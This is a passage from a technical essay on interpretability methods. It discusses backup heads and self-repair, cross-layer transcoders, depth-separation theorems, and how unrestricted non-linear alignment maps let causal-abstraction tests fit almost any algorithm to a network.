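Removing information can also make it harder to identify the component that normally reads it. When GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads called name movers help write "Mary". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

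McGrath and colleagues had described such compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters, in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). In their examples, replacing the output of one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads on a million tokens of general text. Compensation was common but incomplete, and it varied greatly between tokens. Perhaps 30 per cent of it came from the final normalisation. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the vector in the stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and everything else in the stream grows, which partly restores the output without any later block reading the stream.

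A small change in the output after an erasure therefore doesn't prove that nothing was using the erased information. Examining heads one at a time in the intact model doesn't help much either. Gong and colleagues prove that such measurements can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head. Their method ranks heads by how much more each one's removal matters after the name movers have been removed. It ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

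Whether a dormant backup should count as a reader depends on what we want to know. If we want to explain how the network handles ordinary inputs, a head that contributes almost nothing on those inputs probably shouldn't count. But we do have to count the backup when predicting the effect of deleting a component.

### Features that write to many later layers

Recent methods for tracing circuits build long-range connections into their description of the network. A transcoder is a trained substitute for an MLP block that computes the block's output from features, only a few of which are active at once. In the cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, each feature reads the stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output at layer l is

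ŷ_l = Σ_{l′ ≤ l} W_{l′→l} a_{l′}

where a_{l′} holds the activations of the features that read at layer l′ and W_{l′→l} holds the vectors they write at layer l. Some features wrote mainly to one or a few layers and others all the way to the last, with most in between.

These features make explanations much shorter. In graphs of how features influence one another and the output, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders gave a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced that path with features at layer 1.

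A short path doesn't show that information stayed in the stream until a distant layer read it, because the layers in between may have processed it step by step. The LessWrong post *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a hand-built two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer features, as if the answer came straight from the input. The training penalty favours such shortcuts, because letting an active feature write to one more layer adds little to the penalty compared with activating a new feature. In Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer transcoders attributed nearly all of the contribution to the model's top prediction to features in the first two layers, while separate transcoders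 spread the contribution about evenly over the layers.

Accuracy can't settle which picture is right. In a vision model, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds of transcoder performed very similarly when substituted for the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their graphs can hide intermediate steps. The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they can show that information moved from "keys" to "cabinet" but not why an attention head moved it. For measuring how long information goes unused, these graphs are better as a source of hypotheses to test on the original network.

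### A window of k blocks

An intermediate reader would be a window of the next k blocks. A state would encode v if changing v changes what at least one of those blocks adds to the stream, at this position or a later one. Setting k = 1 gives the next-block reader, and a large enough k covers every remaining block. None of the studies above proposes this test, but their results are relevant to choosing k.

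Measured distances are of limited use in choosing k. The median link between heads in GPT-2 small suggests k = 10 blocks. To include nine out of ten links, the window has to span nine layers, or 18 of the model's 24 blocks. From the fourth layer on, a window that long covers the entire remaining network. The distances also describe links between heads in general, and a particular variable may travel a much shorter or longer distance.

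We could instead let k vary and stop at the first block whose weights respond to v. This works for the small network above, where the first response comes at block 4, but real blocks rarely respond by exactly zero. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional stream typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.04, so most neurons respond slightly to almost any change. A change in v can also alter the length of the vector, in which case normalisation rescales everything the block receives. A researcher would have to compare the response with the response to random changes of the same size, and still choose a threshold. Even then, the first block to respond may not be the important one. McGrath and colleagues found later MLPs that seem to cancel part of what attention layers write, and such an MLP could respond to v long before any block uses v to choose an answer.

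Reporting readability as a curve over k avoids choosing a single cut-off. For each k, we would plot how much changing v alters what the next k blocks add to the stream, compared with a random change, and show the effect on the output separately. In the small network, the curve stays at zero for three blocks and jumps at the fourth. If the next block read the variable, the curve would rise immediately, even if the effect on the output were the same. The closest published equivalent is probably the grid in *Amnesic Probing*, which has a row for each layer where a property is erased and a column for each later layer probed. The grid shows where the property is readable again, but not which block reads it.

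A curve of this kind also depends on the prompts. Shu (2026) found in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* that the same change to a relation between entities can push a model's answer in opposite directions depending on how the prompt presents the question. Averaging over both kinds of prompt could cancel these effects and make a variable look unread. For long windows, researchers also need to run the original network, because approximations get worse with distance. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of small changes in their substitute model with those in the real one, they were reasonably similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the errors grew considerably over further layers.

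Anyone who needs a yes or no still has to choose a point on the curve beyond which use counts as too late. The curve is also informative mainly for frozen readers. If we retrain the reader for each k, the best achievable score can never fall as k grows, because a longer reader can match any shorter one by setting its extra blocks to add nothing. The score can rise even for a variable the network never uses, by an amount that depends on how much more each additional block lets the reader compute.

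## How much more can many blocks decode than one?

Adding neurons to a block adds to what a retrained reader can compute, while adding blocks can multiply it. Telgarsky (2015) proved this in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, using a function of a single number. Such results, called depth separations, give a function that a deep network can compute with few neurons but a shallower one can match only with vastly more.

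### Folding a line

The building block is a tent-shaped function on the numbers between 0 and 1:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

T rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying T to its own output gives a graph with two peaks. A third application gives four peaks, and k applications give 2^(k−1) peaks made of 2^k straight pieces. Ten layers of two neurons each, 20 neurons in total, therefore produce a sawtooth of 1,024 pieces.

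A single layer needs at least 1,023 neurons to produce the same sawtooth. A weighted sum of *m* ReLU neurons bends only where one of them switches on or off, so it has at most *m* + 1 pieces. Adding a function with *a* pieces to one with *b* pieces gives at most *a* + *b* pieces, while feeding one into the other can give *a*·*b*. Telgarsky uses this to show that *l* layers of *m* ReLU neurons produce at most (2*m*)^*l* pieces.

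Allowing some error doesn't help a single layer much. For example, 1,024 evenly spaced points might have labels that alternate between 0 and 1. A function with t pieces crosses 1/2 fewer than 2t times, so it divides the points into at most 2t runs and gives every point in a run the same label. In any run of three or more points, at least a third of those labels are wrong. The function therefore mislabels at least a fraction (n − 4t)/3n of n points. A layer of 100 neurons has at most 101 pieces and gets at least 20 per cent of the points wrong, while the 20-neuron stack gets them all right.

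*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the result to every depth. For each k, some ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons computes a function that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k neurons can approximate closely.

### A variable hidden in a binary digit

Suppose a contrived hidden state stores a binary variable v as the k-th binary digit, after the point, of one activation x between 0 and 1. If x is 0.6875, which is 0.1011 in binary, and k is 3, then v is 1. Telgarsky's alternating labels are a special case, because the label at each point i/1,024 is the tenth digit.

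As x grows from 0 to 1, its k-th digit flips 2^k − 1 times. Two ReLU neurons can handle each flip at a position c, because

ReLU(s(x − c)) − ReLU(s(x − c) − 1)

is 0 up to c and 1 from c + 1/s onwards, with a steep ramp in between. Alternately adding and subtracting such steps gives the digit, at a cost of 2(2^k − 1) neurons. An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. The tenth digit takes 2,046 and the eleventh 4,094, so one block can read the tenth digit but not the eleventh. (If a threshold follows the block, a zigzag that crosses it at every flip is enough. That roughly halves the number of neurons and extends the reach by one digit.)

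A stack of blocks can decode many more digits. The first block adds up all 1,023 steps for ten digits instead of reading a single digit, which gives the whole-number part of 1,024x. It subtracts this from 1,024x and writes the remainder to an unused coordinate of the stream. The remainder is also between 0 and 1, and its first digit is the eleventh digit of x, so the next MLP block can repeat the procedure on it. The first block needs 2,047 neurons in total, including one extra neuron to supply 1,024x.

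| Digit to read | Neurons in a single block | Neurons in a stack |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2,046 | 2,046 (one block) |
| 20th | 2,097,150 | 4,093 (two blocks) |
| 30th | 2,147,483,646 | 6,140 (three blocks) |

The calculation is idealised. It assumes that the neurons are ReLUs, although GPT-2 uses a smoother function, that we can choose any weights, and that the attention blocks in between add nothing. It also assumes that x never falls on one of the ramps, which are unavoidable because a ReLU network is continuous and can't jump from 0 to 1. Finally, it leaves out normalisation, which would rescale x by an amount that depends on the rest of the state and so shift every digit boundary.

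The weights would also have to be very large. Each block magnifies its input 1,024 times, so an error of one millionth in x grows to about 0.001 after one block and to about 1 after two, and the remaining digits are lost. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that the sawtooth's advantage from depth disappears if we measure a network's complexity by the size of its weights rather than the number of neurons. If the tent is less than half as tall, its output never reaches the fold at 1/2, and repeating it only shrinks the graph. Training usually penalises large weights, so the digit-reading solution would probably be hard to reach by retraining a reader, even where the architecture allows it.

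### Number formats run out before blocks do

A computer stores x with limited precision. The bfloat16 format, common in large models, keeps 8 significant bits, and float32 keeps 24. For x between 1/2 and 1, the first significant bit is the first digit after the point, so bfloat16 stores nothing beyond the eighth digit. A single block can decode all eight with 510 neurons. In float32, three MLP blocks reach the 24th and last digit, so the other nine in GPT-2 small would have no digits left to decode.

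Smaller values of x can keep binary digits a little further past the point, because significant digits in floating-point formats are counted from the first 1. In bfloat16, the tenth digit can be nonzero only if x is below 1/4. For most values of x, precision still limits this encoding after one block in bfloat16 and after three in float32.

Precision limits what one activation can hide, but a hidden state has hundreds of activations, and a contrived encoding could spread a variable over all of them. An obvious candidate is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of binary features are on. Telgarsky points out that shallow circuits of "and" and "or" gates need exponential size to compute parity. Yet one MLP block can read the parity of 768 features with 768 ReLU neurons, by adding up the features and applying a zigzag function that is 0 at even totals and 1 at odd ones. Parity thus illustrates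 why *From Approximation to Emergence* advises reading depth separations as lower bounds against a particular competing class of networks.

Some functions of many activations do require depth even though their slopes are not extreme. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) found functions that three layers compute efficiently but two layers can approximate only with exponentially many neurons, although their slopes grow only polynomially with the number of inputs. Very little is known about greater depths. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) considers functions that are easy to compute and not too steep. If someone proved that networks of some fixed depth of four or more cannot approximate such a function at reasonable size, the proof would also establish limits on a class of Boolean circuits, a notoriously hard problem.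 So nobody currently knows how much a tenth or thirtieth layer adds for well-behaved encodings within one token's state.

Features that share directions are a more natural case where extra blocks could help. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the hidden state's width must grow nearly quadratically with the number of active features. With a suitable encoding, sparse optimisation needs a width that grows only linearly with that number, up to a logarithmic factor. Sparse optimisation usually works by repeating a simple step, and several blocks could plausibly carry out several such steps. Many blocks might then recover features that a linear readout confuses.

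### Lookups across tokens need depth

When a variable requires several lookups in the prompt, each lookup may depend on the result of the last. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a task of this kind. Given the string "baebcabebdea", a model makes the first hop by starting at the final "a", finding the previous "a" and taking the letter after it, "b". For the second hop, it finds the "b" before that one and takes the letter after it, "c".

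A network can follow k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, rather than k, because it works at all positions in parallel. Once every position has stored where one hop leads, each can look up what is stored at its target to find where two hops lead. The next layer gives four hops, and the one after that gives eight. Trained models followed the same pattern. They did well up to k = 4 with four layers, up to 8 with five, and up to 16, the largest value tested, with six.

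The theory allows any function of each token's state between rounds of attention. Under that assumption, the digit example would need no depth, because a single step could read any digit the state contains. Only moving information between tokens requires depth, and only when attention can move a limited amount at once. Sanford and colleagues note that if a token's state had as many numbers as the prompt has tokens, attention could copy the whole prompt into one state and the next MLP could compute anything from it.

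The matching lower bound, that depth must grow with log k, depends on a conjecture about parallel computing. The conjecture is that machines with limited memory need a number of communication rounds proportional to log N to distinguish one cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes. The bound also assumes that the model's width times its number of heads grows more slowly than k, and that the model stores numbers with about log N bits.

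Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a bound that doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture. The prompt contains L functions as lookup tables, then a query with a separate input for nearly every step. The model has to apply the functions in order, feeding each result into the next. A decoder with L + 1 layers can do this at a very small size, while one with L layers needs a size that grows as a power of the prompt length. The decoder can't save layers by combining steps in pairs, because the query comes last and the earlier positions that hold the tables can't see it. An encoder's tokens see in both directions, so it needs only about log L layers.

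This theorem describes how requirements grow, but it doesn't rule out anything at realistic sizes. It applies when the product of the number of heads, their dimension and the bits of precision is at most n^(2^(−4L)). With two layers of GPT-2 small's heads at 16 bits, that product is 12 × 64 × 16 = 12,288, so the theorem would rule out the two-step task only for prompts of more than 10^1,000 tokens. Real two-layer models may well fail on much shorter prompts, but the proof doesn't show it.

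Other bounds also have restrictions. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that a single layer cannot reliably compose two functions, but only when their domain is larger than the layer's parameters. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) considers depth-first search, which follows each path as far as it goes before backtracking. To get every graph of N nodes right, a one-layer model needs heads × width × precision to grow at least as fast as N². Two layers need only near-linear growth, and further layers exponentially increase how far ahead the model can look. A bound by Yao and colleagues, restated in *AgentVidBench* (2026), shows that a transformer of fixed size fails at some sufficiently long chain of relations. It assumes that attention is independent of the query, which is not true of attention heads in general.

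None of the bounds by Sanford and colleagues or Chen and colleagues depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a common assumption in this kind of work. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a logical formula of a certain form, needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted ETH in October 2026, as did Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Any transformer bound that assumes ETH, or the stronger version known as SETH, has lost its support. The bound may still be true, because the failure of a hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false, as Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. The refutation also doesn't make anything faster in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of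 ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory.

### Retrained depth approaches a test of presence

A retrained reader can even supply information that the original network never had. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes two ways for a k-layer transformer to answer questions that chain k relations, such as "Where was the author's spouse born?" In the first, the hidden state encodes only the current subject, and each layer's MLP is a lookup table whose neuron count is proportional to the number of subjects times the number of relations. In the second, the subject's embedding already contains every answer that k relations can lead to, and the layers only discard the wrong branches. With ten relations and three steps, there are 1,000 branches.

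In the lookup-table version, the facts are in the reader's weights. If we retrained such a reader on questions with their answers, it could learn the facts from the training labels and then appear to decode the birthplace from a hidden state that identifies only the author.

Adding blocks loosens each limit on a retrained reader. A few MLP blocks can extract as much as the precision of a single activation allows, a few more layers allow exponentially more hops, and extra MLPs can store more facts. Since the hidden states almost surely determine the prompt, a deep retrained reader can in principle extract nearly anything that a network of its size could compute from the prompt. For the variables researchers usually care about, the test is then almost the same as asking whether the information is present, as Pimentel and colleagues expected for very expressive components.

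The collapse is not quite complete. Telgarsky (2016) also proved a limit on how many points a ReLU network can fit when their labels are arbitrary. Up to logarithmic factors, that number grows at most in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of layers, so depth brings no exponential gain. There are about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. If we labeled each one by tossing a coin, the hidden state would determine the label, but no reader of feasible size could learn to extract it for prompts in general. Most of the variables that a deep retrained reader excludes are, like this one, variables that nobody would propose.

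A frozen reader is a single function, however many blocks it has. Suppose the remaining network has thirty layers and outputs "yes" if x is above 0.3 and "no" otherwise. Flipping the tenth binary digit of x moves x by 1/1,024. The answer changes only if 0.3 lies between the old value and the new one, which is true for at most one in 512 of the possible values of x. This network doesn't read the tenth digit, though the same architecture with other weights easily could. More frozen layers may compute a more complicated function, which might respond to some odd variables, but we would find those by testing this network rather than by choosing its weights. Any freedom to make the digit matter would have to come from somewhere else, such as the choice of an alignment map.

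## Can any algorithm be made to fit when the whole remaining network is the reader?

A frozen remaining network is a fixed function, but a test for causal abstraction leaves the alignment map φ free. Because of this freedom, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* can show that some invertible φ matches nearly any algorithm to nearly any network that solves the same task. The proof by Sutter and colleagues requires very little of the remaining network, which doesn't need to be deep.

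### The theorem and its assumptions

By Theorem 1, if five assumptions hold, there are alignment maps, one for each layer, under which an algorithm and a network match perfectly in every interchange. The interchanges may insert only values that some input would produce, possibly after other interchanges. Researchers normally restrict interchanges in the same way.

The assumptions are:

- The inputs are countable, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Text meets this condition, because a prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary.
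- Different inputs give different hidden states at every layer.
- Every output is reachable from every layer. For each output, some hidden state makes the remaining network strictly prefer it, without a tie.
- The network is big enough. Each variable in the algorithm can have a neuron of its own, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
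- The network solves the task on every input.

Sutter and colleagues proved the second assumption only for transformers with random weights, and only for the states at all positions taken together. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved it for trained models too, and for the last token's state alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets all the conditions of the later proof.

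The first and last assumptions fail in some of the cases Sutter and colleagues tested. The inputs to their small MLPs are real numbers, which are not countable, and their untrained networks don't solve the task. So the evidence for those networks comes from experiments rather than the theorem.

### A map for four inputs

Suppose the input is two bits, p and q, and the task is to output "yes" if they are equal and "no" if they differ. The hidden state has two numbers. The first, h₁, is 1 if the bits are equal and −1 if they differ, and the second, h₂, is a copy of p. The remaining network outputs "yes" if h₁ is positive. It ignores h₂, because an earlier layer has already computed the answer.

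An algorithm might copy p into a variable v and then compare v with q. If we replace v with its value from a source input, the algorithm outputs "yes" when the source's p equals the base's q. The remaining network makes no such comparison, yet we can build a φ under which the algorithm fits perfectly.

We first number the inputs and let φ turn each one's hidden state into a code that contains its number twice:

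| Input (p, q) | Hidden state (h₁, h₂) | Code | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | yes |
| 0, 1 | (−1, 0) | (2, 2) | no |
| 1, 0 | (−1, 1) | (3, 3) | no |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (4, 4) | yes |

The first coordinate of the code, which stands for v, identifies the whole input, so it also determines p (0 for inputs 1 and 2, 1 for inputs 3 and 4). The second coordinate, which stands for everything else, also identifies the whole input.

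An interchange takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base. With input 3 as the source and input 1 as the base, the result is (3, 1). No input has this code, so we can choose which hidden state it represents. The algorithm compares p = 1 from the source with q = 0 from the base and outputs "no". We therefore choose the hidden state (−1, 31), which no input produces and which the remaining network also maps to "no".

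The algorithm requires these answers for all the combinations:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Base 2 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Base 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Base 4 | no | no | yes | yes |

For each of the twelve mixed codes, with source s and base b, we set h₂ to 10s + b and h₁ to 1 or −1, depending on the required answer. The twelve new hidden states differ from one another and from the original four, so φ is invertible on all sixteen. Every interchange now gives the algorithm's answer, so IIA is 100 per cent.

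The network determines only the four diagonal cells, where an input is its own source. Our choice of φ determined the other twelve. We could have filled those twelve in any of 2¹² = 4,096 ways. Each way corresponds to an algorithm that solves the task but behaves differently under interchanges, and we could have chosen a φ to match any of them.

A linear φ can't do this. Under a linear map, swapping v from input 4 into input 1 adds some amount c to h₁, and swapping it from input 1 into input 4 subtracts the same c. Both inputs start with h₁ = 1, and the algorithm outputs "no" after either swap, so 1 + c and 1 − c would both have to be negative.

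### From four inputs to every prompt

The general proof uses the same two steps. First, there are more real numbers than the countably many inputs, so we can always give the ordinary hidden states codes in which each coordinate identifies the whole state. Second, the mixed codes are also countable, and we must assign each one its own unused hidden state from which the remaining network gives the required answer.

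The third assumption gives one hidden state for each answer, and the others follow from continuity. If the network scores an answer strictly highest at some state, it also does so throughout a small region around that state. The region contains uncountably many states, so uncountably many remain after we remove the countable set already in use. The proof then extends φ to the rest of the space. If the algorithm has variables at several layers, the proof repeats the construction at each layer in turn.

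On a computer, one activation can't identify every prompt, because a 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values. This is a minor obstacle, since researchers usually assign a group of coordinates to each variable. Twenty 16-bit numbers can take about 10^96 combinations of values, more than the 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens.

### Every answer must be reachable

The proof therefore requires only that the remaining network is continuous and that, for each answer, some hidden state produces it. In the four-input example, a threshold on one number is enough. Extra layers would add nothing to the argument, whereas a retrained reader can decode more as it gets deeper.

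If the network gives an answer without a tie on some ordinary input, that answer is reachable, because the input's hidden state produces it. Only outputs that the network never gives could be unreachable. A language model's final hidden state usually has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, so some tokens may never rank first, whatever the hidden state. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely happens in practice.

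The blocks before the unembedding don't put any further answers out of reach. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that a block that normalises its input and adds its result back to the stream is surjective, meaning that for any vector y, some input x makes the stream equal y after the block. We can see why if the normalisation includes the small constant that engineers add to avoid dividing by zero. The normalised vector LN(x) has limited length, so whatever the block adds, f(LN(x)), also has limited length. The function that takes x to y − f(LN(x)) is then continuous and maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it leaves some x in the ball unchanged, and for that x,

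x + f(LN(x)) = y

Any answer reachable from the final hidden state of such a network is therefore also reachable from every earlier layer.

### A ten-layer map for a three-layer network

The theorem proves that a map exists but doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps by gradient descent. Their main task was the shapes task with each shape replaced by a list of four numbers. They trained an MLP with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, which answered more than 99 per cent of inputs correctly, and compared it with three algorithms. The first computes whether each pair is equal and then compares the results. The second stores only whether the first pair is equal and does the rest in one step. The third copies the first object and then does everything else in one step.

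The simplest maps picked out individual neurons. The others were linear maps and reversible neural networks, whose computation can be run exactly backwards. The reversible networks had ten layers, far more than the MLP they were supposed to explain. For each algorithm, the researchers trained on 1.28 million interchanges and tested on 10,000 new ones.

IIA for the first two algorithms fell substantially at the third layer with linear maps, but was near-optimal at all three layers with non-linear maps.

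In the MLP that Sutter and colleagues define, only a matrix multiplication and a softmax follow the third hidden state. With two possible answers, this amounts to a weighted sum and a threshold, the same computation as a linear probe. Non-linear maps could therefore fit the algorithms even when the remaining network was about as short as possible. Shortening the remaining network doesn't prevent trivial alignments if the test still checks only the final answer.

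The short remaining network also explains why linear maps did badly there. If φ and the remaining network are both linear, the final score after an interchange is the sum of one term from the source and one from the base. Suppose we take A (whether the first pair is equal) from the source and keep B (whether the last pair is equal) from the base. The answer should depend on whether A and B agree, but a sum of separate terms can't represent that, just as it can't represent XOR. At least one swap in four must therefore fail, so on balanced data no linear map can exceed 75 per cent, whatever the network has learned.

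Sutter and colleagues interpret the fall as evidence that the information becomes hard to manipulate linearly in deeper layers. The calculation suggests that the fall occurs partly because the remaining computation is linear. A non-linear φ avoids the limit because it can compare A with B itself.

Alignment also worked on randomly initialised MLPs, where the most complex maps reached over 80 per cent IIA at the first layer. When the source and base are different inputs, φ⁻¹ can send the combined code to a hidden state that produces the desired answer. A map can't improve the network's ordinary answers, because φ⁻¹ exactly undoes φ when nothing is swapped. In these untrained networks, spurious alignments were easier to learn at later layers, because less of the network remained.

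In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm each network used because they had trained it to use that algorithm. The task has six objects in three pairs, and the answer is true if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then joins the results with "or". The other checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, then joins the results with "and". They trained one MLP to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to hold the second algorithm's variables there.

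With linear maps at that layer, each network matched its own algorithm almost perfectly. On the other's algorithm, the first network reached only about 75 per cent and the second about 65 per cent. With non-linear maps, these differences almost disappeared, so the more powerful test could no longer be used to identify an algorithm that had been correctly identified with linear maps.

### Language models before training

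Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, in which one named person gives something to another. The algorithm stores whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. The researchers intervened at the middle layer and assigned half of the coordinates to this variable.

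Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps reached perfect IIA in all four sizes at random initialisation. For the two smallest models, IIA was lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that those models' hidden states had come to point in similar directions, which made the relevant information harder to extract with the maps.

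They followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, and the result depended on the kind of map:

| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, including before training |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Mostly the same, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
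| Linear | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

Training clearly changed how easy it was to align the model with the algorithm, but the eight-layer map was too powerful to reveal this. The linear map's IIA followed the model's accuracy much more closely. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear encoding, though they say they can't formally justify the intuition. Even with linear maps, IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the maps may have partly learned the task themselves.

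### Cases where no map worked

The algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. With 1.28 million training interchanges, the reversible network couldn't get above 55 per cent even on the training data, though it fitted more than 99 per cent of them when there were only 1,000. Sutter and colleagues conclude that a suitable map probably exists but is too complicated for a reversible network of that size.

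The distances between hidden states support this explanation. No two inputs in samples of 1.28 million had the same hidden state, but many states were very close together. At the third layer, the smallest distance between inputs that agreed on both equalities was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs that disagreed on at least one. At the input, the figures were 0.085 and 0.16. The MLP kept the identity of the first object only in very small differences, which a map would have to magnify.

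Some failures may come from the search for a map rather than from the network. The researchers trained the 410-million-parameter model five times and found no good map for one of the runs, even though that model had learned the task. They suspect they hadn't tuned the map's training enough. In the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the map's loss stayed level between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly, so a shorter search would have failed.

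Unseen names caused a more informative failure. The main experiments tested on new sentences, but these could contain names from the training set. When the researchers tested with entirely different names, they found no map that worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, non-linear maps were still perfect and linear maps did reasonably well. The paper's discussion describes the failure as if it were general, but the appendix reports it only for the untrained model.

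The difference probably arises because random later layers have no general procedure for producing a name, so the map would have to learn separately, for each name, which hidden states make those layers produce it. This would explain why testing on new names revealed a spurious alignment that testing on new sentences had missed, and it suggests that generalisation could be a useful requirement in its own right. The result doesn't prove that the trained model uses the algorithm, since the researchers didn't test a rival algorithm on the same names.

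### Could the interventions be learned?

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect Theorem 1 to an older debate in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that if we may map physical states to computational states however we like, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. Many philosophers expected that requiring the mapping to respect cause and effect would solve the problem. Theorem 1 is a stronger version of the argument because its maps respect the effects of interventions.

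Geiger, Harding and Icard add that the required interventions were strikingly hard to find, and that even multi-layer reversible networks could not learn them. This is true of the algorithm that copies the first object and of the untrained language model with unseen names, but not of most of the experiments. Reversible networks learned near-perfect maps for the other two algorithms at every layer of the MLP, and perfect maps for the naming task in untrained language models.

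They may have had in mind the map from the proof, in which every coordinate identifies the whole input. Nobody seems to have learned that map, and it would be useless in practice because it is a lookup table with no rule for new inputs. The learned maps did work on new inputs, so they must rely on some regularity in the hidden states. Sutter and colleagues do not identify that regularity.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are nevertheless inclined to accept abstraction under unrestricted maps as a minimal definition of what it means to implement an algorithm. Such a map gives perfect control because it supplies a change to the network with the predicted result for any change to the algorithm's variables. They also think that a claim of implementation in this sense can be true without explaining much.

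Control seems a weak reason to say that a hidden state encodes v. In the four-input example, we have control only because we looked for hidden states that give the right answers. Anyone who can insert arbitrary hidden states can get any answer the rest of the network can produce, with or without an algorithm.

### Would checking the next block help?

A possible remedy is to check the next block's output as well as the final answer. After each interchange, a fixed readout of that output would have to give the source's value of v. Nobody appears to have published a test of this, so the analysis here is an inference from the proof.

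The readout has to be simple and fixed before we choose φ. If any function were allowed, the remedy would exclude almost nothing. As long as the next block's output still identifies the input, some function recovers v from it on every ordinary run, and we could define that function however we liked on the swapped states.

Suppose the next block in the four-input example adds ReLU(h₁) to h₁ and leaves h₂ unchanged, and the readout is a weighted sum with a threshold. One algorithm copies p and compares it with q, and another copies q and compares it with p. If we check only the final answer, each algorithm fits under some φ.

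With the remedy, the algorithm that copies q fails under every φ. When we swap nothing, φ⁻¹ undoes φ, so the map doesn't affect what the next block receives. The readout must therefore compute q from the network's ordinary states. After the block, these states are (−1, 0) and (2, 1) when q is 1, and (2, 0) and (−1, 1) when q is 0. Both pairs add up to (1, 1), so no weighted sum with a threshold can separate them.

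The algorithm that copies p still fits. A readout that checks whether h₂ is above 1/2 gives the right p on all four inputs. For the mixed codes, we keep the earlier construction but make h₂ negative whenever the source's p is 0. For example, with input 1 as the source and input 4 as the base, the code (1, 4) now stands for (−1, −14). The readout gives p = 0 and the final answer is "no", as the algorithm requires. Both checks succeed for all sixteen combinations, although the remaining network still does not use h₂.

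The same reasoning applies to larger networks. The proof fails if v can't be recovered from ordinary inputs with the fixed readout. If it can, the proof requires a hidden state for each required combination of a value of v and a final answer. Any combination that occurs on an ordinary input has such a state, and continuity again provides as many neighbouring states as we need. A combination that never occurs might be unreachable, for instance if the readout and the final answer depend on the same weighted sum. If every required combination is reachable, the construction works as before.

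So if φ is unrestricted, the interchanges add little, and the remedy is nearly the same as probing the next block's output. A linear readout would still exclude many variables, such as the solution to a chess problem in a model that can't play chess. But it would probably admit the apparently useless XORs that Marks found in LLaMA-2-13B, because linear probes could detect them.

A stricter version would apply the readout only to what the next block adds, and not to the whole stream after it. In the example, the block adds 1 if the bits are equal and 0 if they differ, from which no readout can recover either p or q:

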